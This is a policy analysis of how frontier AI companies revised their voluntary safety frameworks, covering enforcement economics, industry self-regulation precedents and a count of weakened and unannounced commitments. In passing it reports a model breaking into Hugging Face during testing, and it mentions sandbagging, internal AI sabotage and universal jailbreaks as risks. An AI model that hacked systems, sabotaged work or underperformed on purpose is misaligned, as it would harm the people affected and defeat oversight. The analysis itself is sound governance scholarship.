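The erosion and correction views differ on why companies revised their promises. On a third view, the reason matters much less than whether anyone outside the company can penalize it for breaking a promise. This view comes mostly from research on older industries, some of which began writing rules for themselves about a century ago.

Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley applied this view to AI in The Economist in 2024. They had left OpenAI's board after it dismissed and then reinstated the chief executive, Sam Altman. They argued that self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives. Gallagher and Greenblatt drew similar conclusions from the companies' safety frameworks.

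### Why sincere companies do too little

*Can Self-Regulation Save Digital Platforms?* (Cusumano, Gawer and Yoffie, 2021) recounts Ian Maitland's 1985 argument that no company can be sure its rivals read their obligations as strictly as it does, so each does less than it would willingly do if it knew the others would match it. Vague rules make this worse. Two AI companies could both promise to act on a "substantial increase" in risk, and the one with the stricter reading would be at a competitive disadvantage, even though both had kept their promises.

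Companies also make promises in order to avoid laws. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, treat this as a kind of bargain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a law would be worth 10 to the public and that campaigning for it would cost the public 4. If companies do nothing, the public campaigns and ends up with 6. If they voluntarily adopt restraints worth 7, the law would add only 3, less than the campaign would cost. The public then gets 7 instead of 6, and the companies escape the stricter law. Maxwell and colleagues show that both sides can gain under certain conditions. They also found that a growing threat of regulation led companies to release fewer toxic chemicals.

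The companies can offer less when the threat of a law is weaker. If campaigning costs 9, restraints worth just over 1 are enough to prevent it, and if it costs more than 10, the companies needn't offer anything. This is consistent with Anthropic citing the lack of effective regulation as one reason for version 3. But it doesn't show that Anthropic made its original promise in order to head off a law, and Karnofsky, at least, hoped the early frameworks would help lead to one.

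Some companies may join a voluntary scheme mainly so they can say they belong to it. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, call a shared code a possible "smoke screen" because it makes careful and careless companies look alike. After an accident, a careless member can say that it followed accepted practice. Lenox (2003), in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*, draws on his research with Andrew King and Jennifer Nash to argue that a scheme that doesn't screen its members will attract weak performers who want this protection, and that they will have less reason to improve once they join.

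King and Lenox also draw on John Meyer and Brian Rowan's 1977 work on formal rules that diverge from what organisations do. A company can adopt a code, appoint the staff and hold the meetings the code requires, and still change very little about its products, without anyone intending to deceive.

AI companies are easier to tell apart than companies that share a single scheme, because each writes its own framework and groups such as SaferAI grade the frameworks. But SaferAI's grades compare only documents, so a company with a detailed framework and hurried tests could score higher than one with a short framework and careful tests.

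### How large and how likely a penalty must be

Without a penalty, each company in the Birch and Cedar example did better by proceeding, whatever the other did. Now suppose a regulator takes 2 points from any company that proceeds.

| | Cedar holds back | Cedar proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| **Birch holds back** | 3 each | Birch 0, Cedar 2 |
| **Birch proceeds** | Birch 2, Cedar 0 | −1 each |

If Cedar holds back, Birch gets 3 by holding back too and 2 by proceeding. If Cedar proceeds, Birch gets 0 by holding back and −1 by proceeding. Birch does better by holding back in both cases, and so does Cedar, so neither has to trust the other or care more about safety than before.

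This assumes that the regulator punishes every breach. If it punishes a breach only with probability *p*, a company that proceeds expects to lose 2*p* points. Whatever the other company does, proceeding is worth 1 point more than holding back (4 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0). The penalty deters a company only if 2*p* is greater than 1, so *p* must be above one half. If *p* is 40%, the expected penalty is 0.8 points, and both companies proceed as they did without a regulator.

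A penalty deters a company from breaking a promise only if its size multiplied by its probability exceeds what the company gains by breaking the promise. If that gain rose from 1 to 3, a penalty of 2 would be too small even if it were certain. An enforcer that is strong enough today can therefore become too weak as the market grows.

The probability of punishment is the chance that someone detects a breach multiplied by the chance that someone then acts on it. If an auditor detects 80% of breaches and the regulator punishes half of those, the overall probability is 40%, which is too low. A perfect auditor doesn't help much if nobody acts on the findings, unless publishing them hurts the company. Enormous fines don't help much either if the regulator can't see what happens inside the company. Proposals to audit AI companies often don't specify what happens after a bad report, which matters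 as much as the audit in this calculation.

Audits must also be accurate. If the regulator wrongly punishes careful companies 10% of the time, a company that holds back expects to lose 0.2, and the chance of punishing a company that proceeds must exceed 60% to deter it. Such errors are a real worry in AI, because an outside auditor would have to interpret the same ambiguous biology tests that Anthropic struggled with.

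A larger fine can make up for poor detection only if the company can pay it. If just 5% of breaches lead to punishment, the fine has to exceed 20 points, which may be more than the company has. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, discusses this as the problem of "judgment-proof" companies, whose assets wouldn't cover the harm they might cause. Even a very rich company might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophe.

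Trout, who works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, suggests using insurers as enforcers. An insurer can inspect a developer, charge more for risky behaviour and refuse cover, so carelessness costs money before any accident happens. But insurance weakens a customer's reason to be careful, since someone else will pay. Insurers have sometimes underpriced risks to win business, or encouraged customers to meet formal requirements without becoming safer. Trout concludes that insurance would need a carefully designed legal mandate to do much good. He favours a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by its policyholders, that would cover a few major developers against catastrophe. Each developer would then have a financial reason to worry about the others' safety.

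The penalty also has to apply to every serious competitor. If Birch faces the fine and Cedar, in another country, does not, Birch holds back and scores 0 while Cedar proceeds and scores 4, the same result as when Birch made its promise alone. Enforcement in one country can make a company keep its promise without solving the collective problem.

### When industries have kept their own rules

Hollywood's rules had little effect until someone could punish a studio for ignoring them. According to Cusumano and colleagues, the studios founded a trade association in 1922, largely to prevent censorship, but producers mostly dismissed its guidelines as bad for business. The association wrote a stricter code in 1930 and enforced it loosely until a Catholic group threatened boycotts. The association then introduced fines of $25,000, and by 1945 it was overseeing 95% of American films.

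Video-game companies set up a ratings board after members of Congress threatened in 1993 to regulate them. The board can fine a company up to $1 million for submitting misleading material, and in 2009 the Federal Trade Commission judged its code the strongest among the three entertainment industries it examined. Cigarette makers also adopted guidelines advising against sponsoring programmes for young audiences, but these had little effect, and the average teenager still saw more than 100 cigarette advertisements a month. The advertisements stopped airing on American television in 1971, after Congress banned them.

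Cusumano and colleagues suggest that cost explains much of the difference. Ratings seem to have hurt film and game sales less, while cigarette companies expected to sell fewer cigarettes if they advertised less. AI companies' promises to publish test results are more like film ratings, and their promises to pause training are much more like giving up cigarette advertising. If companies kept the first kind of promise, that would be only weak evidence that they would keep the second.

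According to the literature, an industry's own rules tend to work when it has few companies, when those companies share a reputation, when they can inspect one another, when expulsion would harm a company, and when a regulator is ready to step in.

Only a few companies develop frontier AI. This helps voluntary promises hold, because one or two members of a small group may value the common benefit enough to contribute more than their share. But similarity between members also matters, and AI companies differ a lot. Google and Meta have huge advertising businesses, while Anthropic and OpenAI depend mainly on their models.

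AI companies probably share a reputation to some extent. Jennifer Nash writes that trade associations impose environmental codes only in industries that the public or government regards as unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking self-control. Critics already describe AI this way. Trout expects an AI equivalent of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident to damage the whole industry. A shared reputation gives companies a reason to write common rules but little reason to obey them, because each company is tempted to rely on the others' efforts.

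Mutual inspection is mostly missing, and the difficulty is only partly technical. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) assessed twenty ways to monitor, verify or control AI models in use and found that major providers already run the underlying technology for fifteen. But these tools are reliable only if the company running the model cooperates, which is a serious weakness if that company is under suspicion.

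Safety frameworks also have no membership from which a company could be expelled, because each company writes its own. Even a common scheme would face the difficulty Lenox describes, which is that competition law limits how harshly members can punish each other and a company that dislikes the punishment can leave. When King and Lenox studied the chemical industry's association, it had never expelled a member for failing to meet its safety code.

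A regulator that can step in when needed solves some of these problems, because companies cannot opt out of the law. Cusumano and colleagues cite a description of the American nuclear regulator as a "gorilla in the closet" behind the industry's own inspectors. AI has the beginnings of such a regulator in places like California, but the White House accord of September 2026 is still voluntary. Frontier AI therefore has few enough companies, and perhaps enough of a shared reputation, to make common rules possible, but it has much less of what makes companies obey them.

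### Norms, staff and customers

Some scholars think this account is too pessimistic about companies. Gunningham and Rees (1997), in *Industry Self-Regulation*, argued that self-regulation can work well in at least some settings. They thought economists had largely ignored it because economics focuses on individuals instead of groups, and that regulatory theorists had dismissed it too early. An industry can develop its own morality, and companies can make responsibility part of their routines.

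King and Lenox describe how self-regulation might work without formal penalties. Executives may feel ashamed when their peers see them lagging, and new norms may change what managers want. Companies may also learn better methods from each other, and these spread easily if they save money. King and Lenox then tested these ideas on the chemical industry's programme and concluded that effective self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions.

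That evidence comes from one industry and doesn't show that norms never work. Anthropic lost its Pentagon contract when it refused to allow unrestricted use of its model, and no regulator had required it to refuse. Shared learning could also help AI companies make cheap improvements in testing or security, but it is much less likely to help them pause, because pausing doesn't pay for itself.

The other reply is that governments aren't the only ones who can punish a company. Customers can leave, activists can protest or sue, and good candidates can work elsewhere. In the two-company example, a loss of 2 points has the same effect whether it comes from a fine or from staff resigning. These people can also count as outside enforcers if they can reliably detect a breach and punish it heavily.

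Lenox doubts that they usually can. Outsiders with poor information tend to attack companies for their size and visibility rather than for bad behavior. A company that publishes more about itself may attract more criticism by giving critics more to examine. If this happens with AI risk reports, the most open company could suffer the most, and its rivals would learn to disclose less.

Employees are better placed, because they can see what happens inside the company. They may be the strongest check on a company that no regulator supervises, especially one that depends on a few people it cannot easily replace. But they need a clear promise to hold the company to, and a change like Alder's, from "will stop" to "may stop", leaves them without one. Informal enforcement therefore depends partly on the wording of the promise, which companies control.

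### A prediction for every industry

This view predicts that companies in any industry will keep a promise that has become burdensome if an outsider is likely to detect a breach and make breaking the promise worse for the company than keeping it. Otherwise, it predicts that they will weaken or abandon the promise, however sincere they were at the start. The prediction doesn't apply to promises that are easy to keep, because companies will keep those without any threat.

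On this view, a credible threat of punishment counts as enforcement, even if nobody has carried it out yet. Promises should therefore get firmer when a law looks likely and looser when the threat recedes. Critics who blame competition expect something similar for AI. The enforcement view also predicts that a competitive industry will keep even costly promises if the penalties apply to every company.

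This prediction can become impossible to refute, because whenever a company keeps its word, someone can find a customer or politician who might have been angry if it hadn't. A fair test requires identifying the enforcer, and roughly what it could do, before looking at how the company behaved. Evidence would count against the view if it showed that companies had kept expensive promises for years with no such enforcer, or that they broke them as often under a regulator that could detect and punish a breach as they did without one.

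Enforcement can also preserve a bad rule. American studios obey the film industry's rating system, which still affects their revenues, but the system also favours them financially. Cusumano and colleagues cite a study which found that the industry's raters are more lenient than foreign regulators towards violent films that appeal to teenagers.

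## What the safety frameworks said and say now

The wording of the safety frameworks is a test of both the erosion and correction views, because it shows whether companies mainly loosened the clauses that could stop a product and whether their stated reasons fit what they removed.

In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected every public version of twelve companies' frameworks and compared successive versions one commitment at a time. Zhu classified about three-quarters of the material changes to existing commitments as weakenings. This count gives small and large changes the same weight, so it helps to read the clauses themselves to see which changes matter.

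### Anthropic's pause commitment

In version 1.0 of its policy, from September 2023, Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could not keep up with its own safety procedures. It first loosened this promise in October 2024, sixteen months before the rewrite that drew much criticism. Under version 2.0, if a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that weren't ready, Anthropic would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, could approve faster or simpler temporary measures that gave the same assurance.

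Zhu found no mention of this change in Anthropic's account of the revision. The company said it was maintaining its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. That was partly true. Temporary measures leave nobody worse off if they give the same assurance, and in version 2.2 Anthropic still made a firm promise to pause training if a new model matched or exceeded one that needed ASL-3 security and that security wasn't in place. Anthropic had also strengthened its promise about deleting the weights of a dangerous model. In 2023 executives would only "consider" deleting them, while version 2.2 had a clause under which Anthropic "will delete" them.

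Version 3.0 removed both the stop on training and the promise to delete weights. In their place, Anthropic now makes three promises that depend on its competitors:

- If Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and deployment as needed, but only while it believes it has a significant lead.
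- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match or exceed their safeguards and delay until it does.
- If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

The two promises to delay cover less than they seem to, because Anthropic defines "highly capable" entirely by a model's ability to automate AI research. If a model could replace a leading weapons scientist but not automate AI research, Anthropic would have to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses of the model, identify the most worrying routes to a weapon and advise policymakers about them. It would not have to delay the model, though it says it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases its promises don't cover.

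The definition of automated research has also changed since February 2026. Anthropic first set the threshold at a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. Under version 3.4, a model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The threshold is also crossed if two years of AI progress happen in one, probably because of automation, and progress seems likely to accelerate further. For example, if the effective scale of AI training normally grows ninefold in a year, it would have to grow 81-fold (9 × 9) in one year.

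In July, Anthropic excluded the case where AI tools only offset a slowdown in research. If the rate of progress would have halved without the tools but stays at its usual level with them, the threshold is not met, even though the tools have doubled the speed of research. Anthropic reasons that the slowdown and the tools' effect may continue to cancel out, so there is less reason to expect a runaway acceleration. This is a sensible way to detect one, but it also means the promises to delay apply in fewer situations.

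Anthropic cited the collective action problem as its reason for dropping the unconditional commitment to pause. It didn't claim that the danger had fallen, and two weeks before publishing version 3.0 it had said that ruling out dangerous research abilities was getting harder.

### How far rivals can change Anthropic's obligations

By version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic had widened its 2023 exception for extreme emergencies to cover cases where rivals were less careful. Since version 3.0, rivals' conduct has shaped the entire policy, which separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

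Anthropic's obligations can now become stricter or looser depending on what its competitors do. If all of its relevant rivals had excellent safeguards and could prove it, Anthropic would have to match them or wait. But it admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether they do. To justify going ahead, Anthropic can also cite the risk that other companies' models already create.

### Anthropic's security standard

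Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard on 14 May 2025, just before releasing the first model the standard covered. Until then, the standard had required protection against all insiders except "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as an employee recruited by a very capable foreign government. Version 2.2 excluded all state-compromised insiders, as well as sophisticated insiders with no government behind them, such as a skilled employee who decides alone to steal the model.

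Anthropic gave its reasons in the policy's changelog. The weapons threat it was worried about involved large numbers of people using an unguarded model. It thought a universal jailbreak, a trick that defeats a model's safeguards across many requests, was more likely to lead to this than theft. Few employees could steal the model. The threat from automated research came mainly from AI systems sabotaging work inside the company, which doesn't require theft.

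These reasons suggest that the risk from insiders was low, but not that it had fallen, and the changelog cites no new test or incident. The argument about weapons is also weaker than the one about sabotage. A single thief could give everyone an unguarded copy by posting the weights online, so it isn't very reassuring that only a few employees could steal them.

Version 3.0 made a larger change to security. In March 2025, Anthropic had identified thresholds that would require safeguards beyond ASL-3, including one for models that could substantially help the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state. Anthropic now recommends the stronger security for such models, roughly the fourth of RAND's five levels, to the whole industry, but says it "cannot commit to following" these industry-wide recommendations on its own.

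Anthropic's own plans are more modest. For the more serious weapons threshold, it promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3 across more uses. For automated research, it promises ambitious security research and detailed logs of its internal AI development. It again gave the collective action problem as the reason. Karnofsky added a reason based on cost and feasibility, that the company could not have built the stronger security in time. Neither reason implies that thieves had become less capable or that stolen models had become less dangerous.

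Anthropic's May 2026 change to the more serious weapons threshold is harder to classify. The original version covered models that could "significantly help" a team build weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. The new one requires more help from the model, which must do work that would otherwise need one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists, but it requires less harm, since the weapon need only be about as damaging as COVID-19. Anthropic said the new wording better tracked the threat it was concerned about.

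### What else Anthropic added and removed

The October 2024 revision is the best example of the two-way correction that defenders describe. Anthropic stopped treating a model's ability to survive and copy itself as an automatic trigger for stronger safeguards, and made it a prompt for further testing. It now believed that the abilities it had originally specified didn't call for ASL-3 protection. It also added a threshold for models that could significantly speed up AI research, and replaced a fixed list of tests with a duty to make a positive case that a model was far enough from each threshold. Here the company did claim lower risk, but its changelog cites no results to support the claim.

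Anthropic also dropped some promises that would have forced it to prepare early. For example, it had promised to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it developed models at the current one. It dropped that promise in March 2025, saying that thresholds don't fall naturally into levels and that the promise added needless complexity. Anthropic announced on its updates page that it would reconsider its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards, but it mentioned the dropped promise only in the policy's changelog.

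In its February 2026 rewrite, Anthropic removed two more commitments without identifying them. The first was to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards but did not yet have a clear threshold. The second was to carry out a comprehensive assessment whenever a model was notably more capable, which Anthropic defined as a fourfold increase in effective compute. Zhu found that the announcement described the new schedule of risk reports but did not mention removing the compute trigger.

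Some of the new duties partly fill that gap. Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from sabotage or automated research than any model it has analysed publicly. This trigger depends on the company's judgement and replaces a numerical one. Anthropic also commissions a roughly annual outside review of whether it followed the policy's main procedures, but the reviewers don't assess whether its decisions were right.

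Version 3.4, from July 2026, loosened one reporting rule and tightened another. Anthropic now has to show the unredacted risk reports to at least 200 employees, instead of to all staff with regular clearance. Anthropic said the company was growing and some of the information was too sensitive to share so widely. It must also disclose every redaction in the public version. Version 3.4 was the latest in Zhu's inventory, which dates from about September 2026.

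### OpenAI

OpenAI replaced its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) with Version 2 in April 2025. It announced the change in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), promising a sharper focus on the most important risks and stronger requirements for reducing them.

Part of that focus came from tracking fewer categories. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has three Tracked Categories, the areas in which a model can trigger required safeguards. They are biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI removed persuasion, which in 2023 had a Critical threshold for models that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their interests.

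OpenAI now tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. OpenAI put autonomous replication and sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on tests, into a separate group called Research Categories, for risks it understands less well or cannot yet test properly.

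OpenAI said that persuasion did "not fit the criteria for inclusion" in its Preparedness Framework. This explains why the framework no longer covers persuasion, but it doesn't show that models had become less persuasive. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, called the argument "entirely unpersuasive", because a problem that needs a response from society can still need one from the developer. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to meet specific legal obligations. It restores part of the subject by covering harmful manipulation, and it also covers loss of control.

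Version 2 also introduced a competitor clause, under which OpenAI "may adjust" its own requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. According to a press report, *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements if a rival lab* (2025), the company would first confirm that the risk had changed and announce the adjustment publicly. It would also have to judge that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

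These conditions are stricter than Anthropic's clause of the same period in requiring that the rival has already released its system. OpenAI listed the clause in its changelog. The usual argument for such clauses concerns how much one company's restraint achieves, not whether the danger has decreased.

The changelog listed twelve items but didn't mention some of the wording that had been loosened. In 2023, OpenAI had promised to "continue to enable external research and government access" so that outsiders could help test its models. Zhu found only a discretionary clause on third-party evaluation in version 2. A new footnote also exempts from additional safety measures most models that OpenAI makes by fine-tuning or compressing a model below the High threshold. This is reasonable when the new model is just a smaller copy, but fine-tuning can add abilities, so the scope of the exemption matters,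 and it depends on how OpenAI interprets the word "ordinarily" in the footnote.

An outside comparison from the time, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, found that OpenAI had improved the framework by explaining more clearly how tests and safeguards fit together and by giving much more attention to the danger of a misaligned model used inside the company. But OpenAI hadn't said how confident it needed to be that its safeguards worked. The reviewer concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

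OpenAI announced another rewrite on 18 August 2026, citing evidence of higher risk. Its unreleased Astra model might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, and during testing one of its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI said the framework, most of which dated from 2023, no longer fitted the systems it was building. The company had also introduced monitoring meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity, which required roughly 20% extra computing. The first visible change was a stricter rule making this monitoring mandatory for reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on its most capable models.

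OpenAI had apparently still not published a replacement by mid-November 2026. In September, it rated Astra its first Critical model in *Path to Astra*, which linked to the April 2025 update as the company's current framework. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protections against misuse after release. It is an overview of the company's practices, not a numbered revision of the framework. Version 2 therefore appears to remain in force, and it isn't yet clear whether the rewrite will keep the competitor clause or restore any of the removed commitments.

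### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind published its first framework in May 2024, version 2.0 in February 2025 and version 3.0 that September. A few changed words in version 3.0 made the threshold for automated research much harder to test. In version 2.0, a model reached the first level if it "can or has been used" to speed up AI progress substantially, "(e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". In version 3.0, a model reached that level if it "has been used" to speed up progress substantially "from historical rates".

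The new baseline matters too, although the removal of "2x" attracted more attention. If AI progress ran at a rate of 1 from 2020 to 2024 and 1.5 in 2025, the old example would put the threshold at about 2. If Google DeepMind used the 2025 rate as its historical rate, a doubling would now mean reaching 3, and without the "2x" figure the threshold needn't mean a doubling. The removal of "can" may be more serious, because a model that could cause the speed-up no longer meets the threshold until someone has used it that way, which is late for a warning. Zhu notes that Google DeepMind's announcement described its capability definitions as "sharpened", but this one became less exact. In any case, "sharpened" describes the drafting and is not evidence of lower risk.

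Other edits gave Google DeepMind more discretion. It had promised that red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, would lead to updates of its safety case, the written argument that a model is safe enough. Under version 3.0, it "may" update the case if it thinks this necessary. It also replaced three named councils with an "appropriate governance function", so outsiders can no longer tell from the text which body must approve a decision. Finally, it added a provision, not in version 2.0, that lets it consider in release decisions how much risk a model adds to what competitors' models already pose. The announcement did not spell out any of these changes.

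Version 3.1, from April 2026, mostly made the framework stricter. By Zhu's count, Google DeepMind strengthened ten commitments, weakened six and added eleven. It also included an itemised list of changes in the document. The count is evidence against the view that the frameworks only ever get weaker, but it gives a new reporting step the same weight as a new condition for release, so it can't show whether version 3.1 made up for what version 3.0 had loosened.

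### Meta, xAI and Microsoft

Meta's April 2026 revision mostly added commitments, 57 of them by Zhu's count. The most important change to an existing commitment replaced "Do not release" with "Deploy with mitigations" as the response to a high-risk model. This changed less than the labels suggest, because the old framework also called for Meta to reduce the risk to a moderate level, and the new one still forbids release unless Meta has validated safeguards that do this and has strong additional evidence that they can resist attack. Meta disclosed the change in its changelog, but gave no reason there and no evidence that such models had become less dangerous. Meta was less open in March 2025, when it replaced its framework with a file that had the same version number but no longer covered models that merely match the most capable ones available.

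xAI has mostly made its promises less specific, and Zhu found no public explanation for any of its revisions. In August 2025 it replaced a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. In its December 2025 framework, it would release a model only if the model was dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie. By June 2026, xAI had replaced this with unspecified criteria for acceptable risk and a margin of security. The old limit was so lenient that losing it may not have made anyone less safe, but a reader could at least check whether xAI had met it.

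Microsoft's February 2026 revision weakened its framework in more places than it strengthened it, though most of the changes were modest. Microsoft had promised to discuss improvements to the framework every six months, and now promises to do so at least every twelve. The company said it changed the schedule "to align with regulatory obligations", which is an administrative reason rather than one based on risk. It may have been referring to the European Union's code of practice for AI companies, which requires an assessment at least every twelve months. If so, Microsoft loosened a stricter voluntary promise because of a legal minimum.

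### The main changes side by side

| Company | Clause | Before | After | Direction | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Pause (2023 to 2026) | Pause whenever safeguards fall behind | Delay only in certain competitive situations, for models that automate AI research | Weaker | One company's pause may not reduce overall risk |
| Anthropic | Competitors (2023 to 2026) | Loosen only in an extreme emergency | Company plans separate from industry recommendations; some duties depend on rivals | Mostly weaker | Overall risk depends on all developers |
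| Anthropic | ASL-3 security (May 2025) | Excludes only highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders | Excludes all state-compromised and all sophisticated insiders | Weaker | These insiders add little to the relevant threats |
| Anthropic | Security beyond ASL-3 (February 2026) | Required at higher thresholds | Recommended to the whole industry | Weaker | Anthropic cannot commit to it alone |
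| Anthropic | Risk reports (February 2026) | No regular report on overall risk | One every three to six months | Stronger | Transparency and accountability |
| OpenAI | Persuasion (April 2025) | Tracked, with a Critical threshold | Not tracked | Weaker | Does not fit the new criteria |
| OpenAI | Competitors (April 2025) | No such clause | May adjust safeguards after a rival's high-risk release | Weaker | The rival's release may change the risk |
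| OpenAI | Outside access (April 2025) | Will continue to enable research and government access | Third-party evaluation at OpenAI's discretion | Weaker | None in the changelog |
| Google DeepMind | Automated research (September 2025) | "Can or has been used"; example of 2x the 2020–2024 rate | "Has been used"; faster than "historical rates" | Weaker | Definitions "sharpened" |
| Google DeepMind | Oversight (September 2025) | Three named councils | "Appropriate governance function" | Weaker | Not spelled out in the announcement |
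| Meta | High-risk models (April 2026) | "Do not release"; reduce the risk | Release only with validated safeguards | Mixed | None in the changelog entry |
| xAI | Release threshold (June 2026) | Dishonest less than half the time on MASK | Unspecified risk criteria | Weaker | No explanation published |
| Microsoft | Framework review (February 2026) | Every six months | At least every twelve months | Weaker | Alignment with regulation |

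## Measuring change in the frameworks

Any list of notable edits depends on who picks them. A critic might start with Anthropic's pause commitment, while a defender might start with its new risk reports. Zhu tried to avoid this problem by counting every material change under one set of written rules. Other researchers have graded whole frameworks or whole companies, sometimes year after year. Counts and grades can give opposite results because a framework can lose many old promises and still earn a better grade for its new ones.

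### How Zhu counts changes

Zhu collected every public version of the twelve companies' frameworks, along with any account the companies had published of their revisions. Seven companies had published at least two versions, which gave 19 pairs of consecutive versions. Zhu traced twelve of those pairs from beginning to end.

To trace changes, Zhu first split the older version into separate commitments. Promises of any strength counted, from "must" to "may". A present-tense statement, such as "we test our models", counted as a firm promise because in a policy it describes a standing practice. Zhu then looked for each commitment's counterpart in the newer version and recorded whether the company had kept, strengthened, weakened or removed it, or moved it to another document or a non-binding list of recommendations. Commitments found only in the newer version counted as additions. If a commitment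 became stricter in one respect and looser in another, Zhu counted it as weakened.

The rules also treat "will" as stronger than "aim to", and "aim to" as stronger than "may". Dropping an item from a list that begins with "including" counts as a material change, because the commitment had covered everything named in the list, but dropping one from a list that begins with "for example" does not, because the commitment still applies without the example.

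Zhu then compared each material change with the company's own account of the revision. Zhu coded a change as announced if someone who read only that account would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction. A change was partly announced if the account identified the commitment, or the group it belonged to, without making the direction clear, and silent otherwise. For example, when Microsoft moved its framework reviews from every six months to at least every twelve, its changelog mentioned "adjusting the update cadence". Zhu coded this change as partly announced because a reader would know that the schedule had changed but not that reviews could now be less frequent.

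This gives two measures of silence. The strict rate treats partly announced changes as silent, and the lenient rate does not.

OpenAI's April 2025 revision illustrates how the rates are calculated. Zhu found 41 commitments in the 2023 version. OpenAI weakened, removed or moved 30 of them, strengthened two and left nine materially unchanged. It also added 10, for a total of 42 material changes. OpenAI announced 18 of these changes, partly announced 14 and did not announce 10. The strict rate is therefore (14 + 10) / 42, or 57%, and the lenient rate is 10 / 42, or 24%.

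One of the silent changes is a footnote about models that OpenAI makes by fine-tuning, compressing or distilling a model that is below the High threshold (distilling means training a new model on an existing one's outputs). The footnote ordinarily exempts these new models from additional safety measures, so it counts as a material weakening. It is silent because none of the twelve items in OpenAI's changelog covers it. OpenAI's competitor clause is also a weakening, but Zhu coded it as announced because the changelog lists it. These codes do not depend on whether the change was a good idea.

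### What the count found

Zhu coded 710 commitments across the twelve pairs, counting a commitment again each time it appeared in a later pair. Companies gave some account of eight of the revisions. Those eight contained 392 material changes, of which 64% were silent on the strict measure and 30% on the lenient one.

| Revision | Weakened, removed or moved | Strengthened | Added | Silent (strict) | Silent (lenient) |
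|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 47 | 10 | 22 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI Beta to 2 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft 2025 to 2026 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | 11 | 4 | 9 | 71% | 25% |
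| xAI, four revisions | 43 | 23 | 22 | No account | No account |

The silence rates leave out xAI, which published no account of any of its revisions. This omission makes the industry look more open than it is. Counting xAI's 88 material changes as silent would raise the strict rate to 71% and the lenient rate to 43%.

The totals also leave out five Anthropic revisions for which the company published a redline, a marked-up copy that shows every edit. Zhu doesn't count any change in a redlined revision as silent, so didn't trace these five for the main count. One of them is the May 2025 revision in which Anthropic loosened its rule on insiders, so the totals omit one of the edits critics complain about most. As a check, Zhu separately traced the redlined revision from version 3.0 to 3.1 and found five material changes, four of them weakenings. The redline showed all five, but Anthropic's two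 written summaries, taken without it, did not fully announce two of them.

A long explanation can still give readers little information about individual changes. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 was more than 14,000 words long, yet 67% of the changes were silent on the strict measure. Google DeepMind covered version 3.1 in 358 words, in six items, and had the lowest rate of silent changes on that measure. Companies that listed more separate items tended to have lower rates of silent changes, although eight revisions are too few to establish a pattern.

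The rates also depend on the unit counted. If a company loosens a paragraph containing three promises and doesn't mention it, that is three silent changes if one counts promises, but one if one counts paragraphs. Zhu repeated the calculation by section, counting a section as announced if the company had announced any change in it. The strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%.

### What the 75% figure leaves out

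Zhu found that companies weakened, removed or moved 230 of the 306 existing commitments they materially changed, or 75%. This share is fairly robust, staying between 67% and 78% when any one company is left out and falling to 70% when commitments that became both stricter and looser are excluded.

Weakenings made up 75% of the changes, outnumbering strengthenings by three to one, but most commitments did not weaken. The older versions in the twelve pairs contained about 540 commitments. About 43% of these became weaker, 14% became stronger, and 43% did not materially change.

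The figure also excludes 173 commitments that companies added. Including them brings the total to about 480 material changes, of which 48% are weakenings. That share depends heavily on Meta, which wrote a much fuller framework in 2026 and accounts for a third of the additions. Without Meta, 55% of the changes are weakenings.

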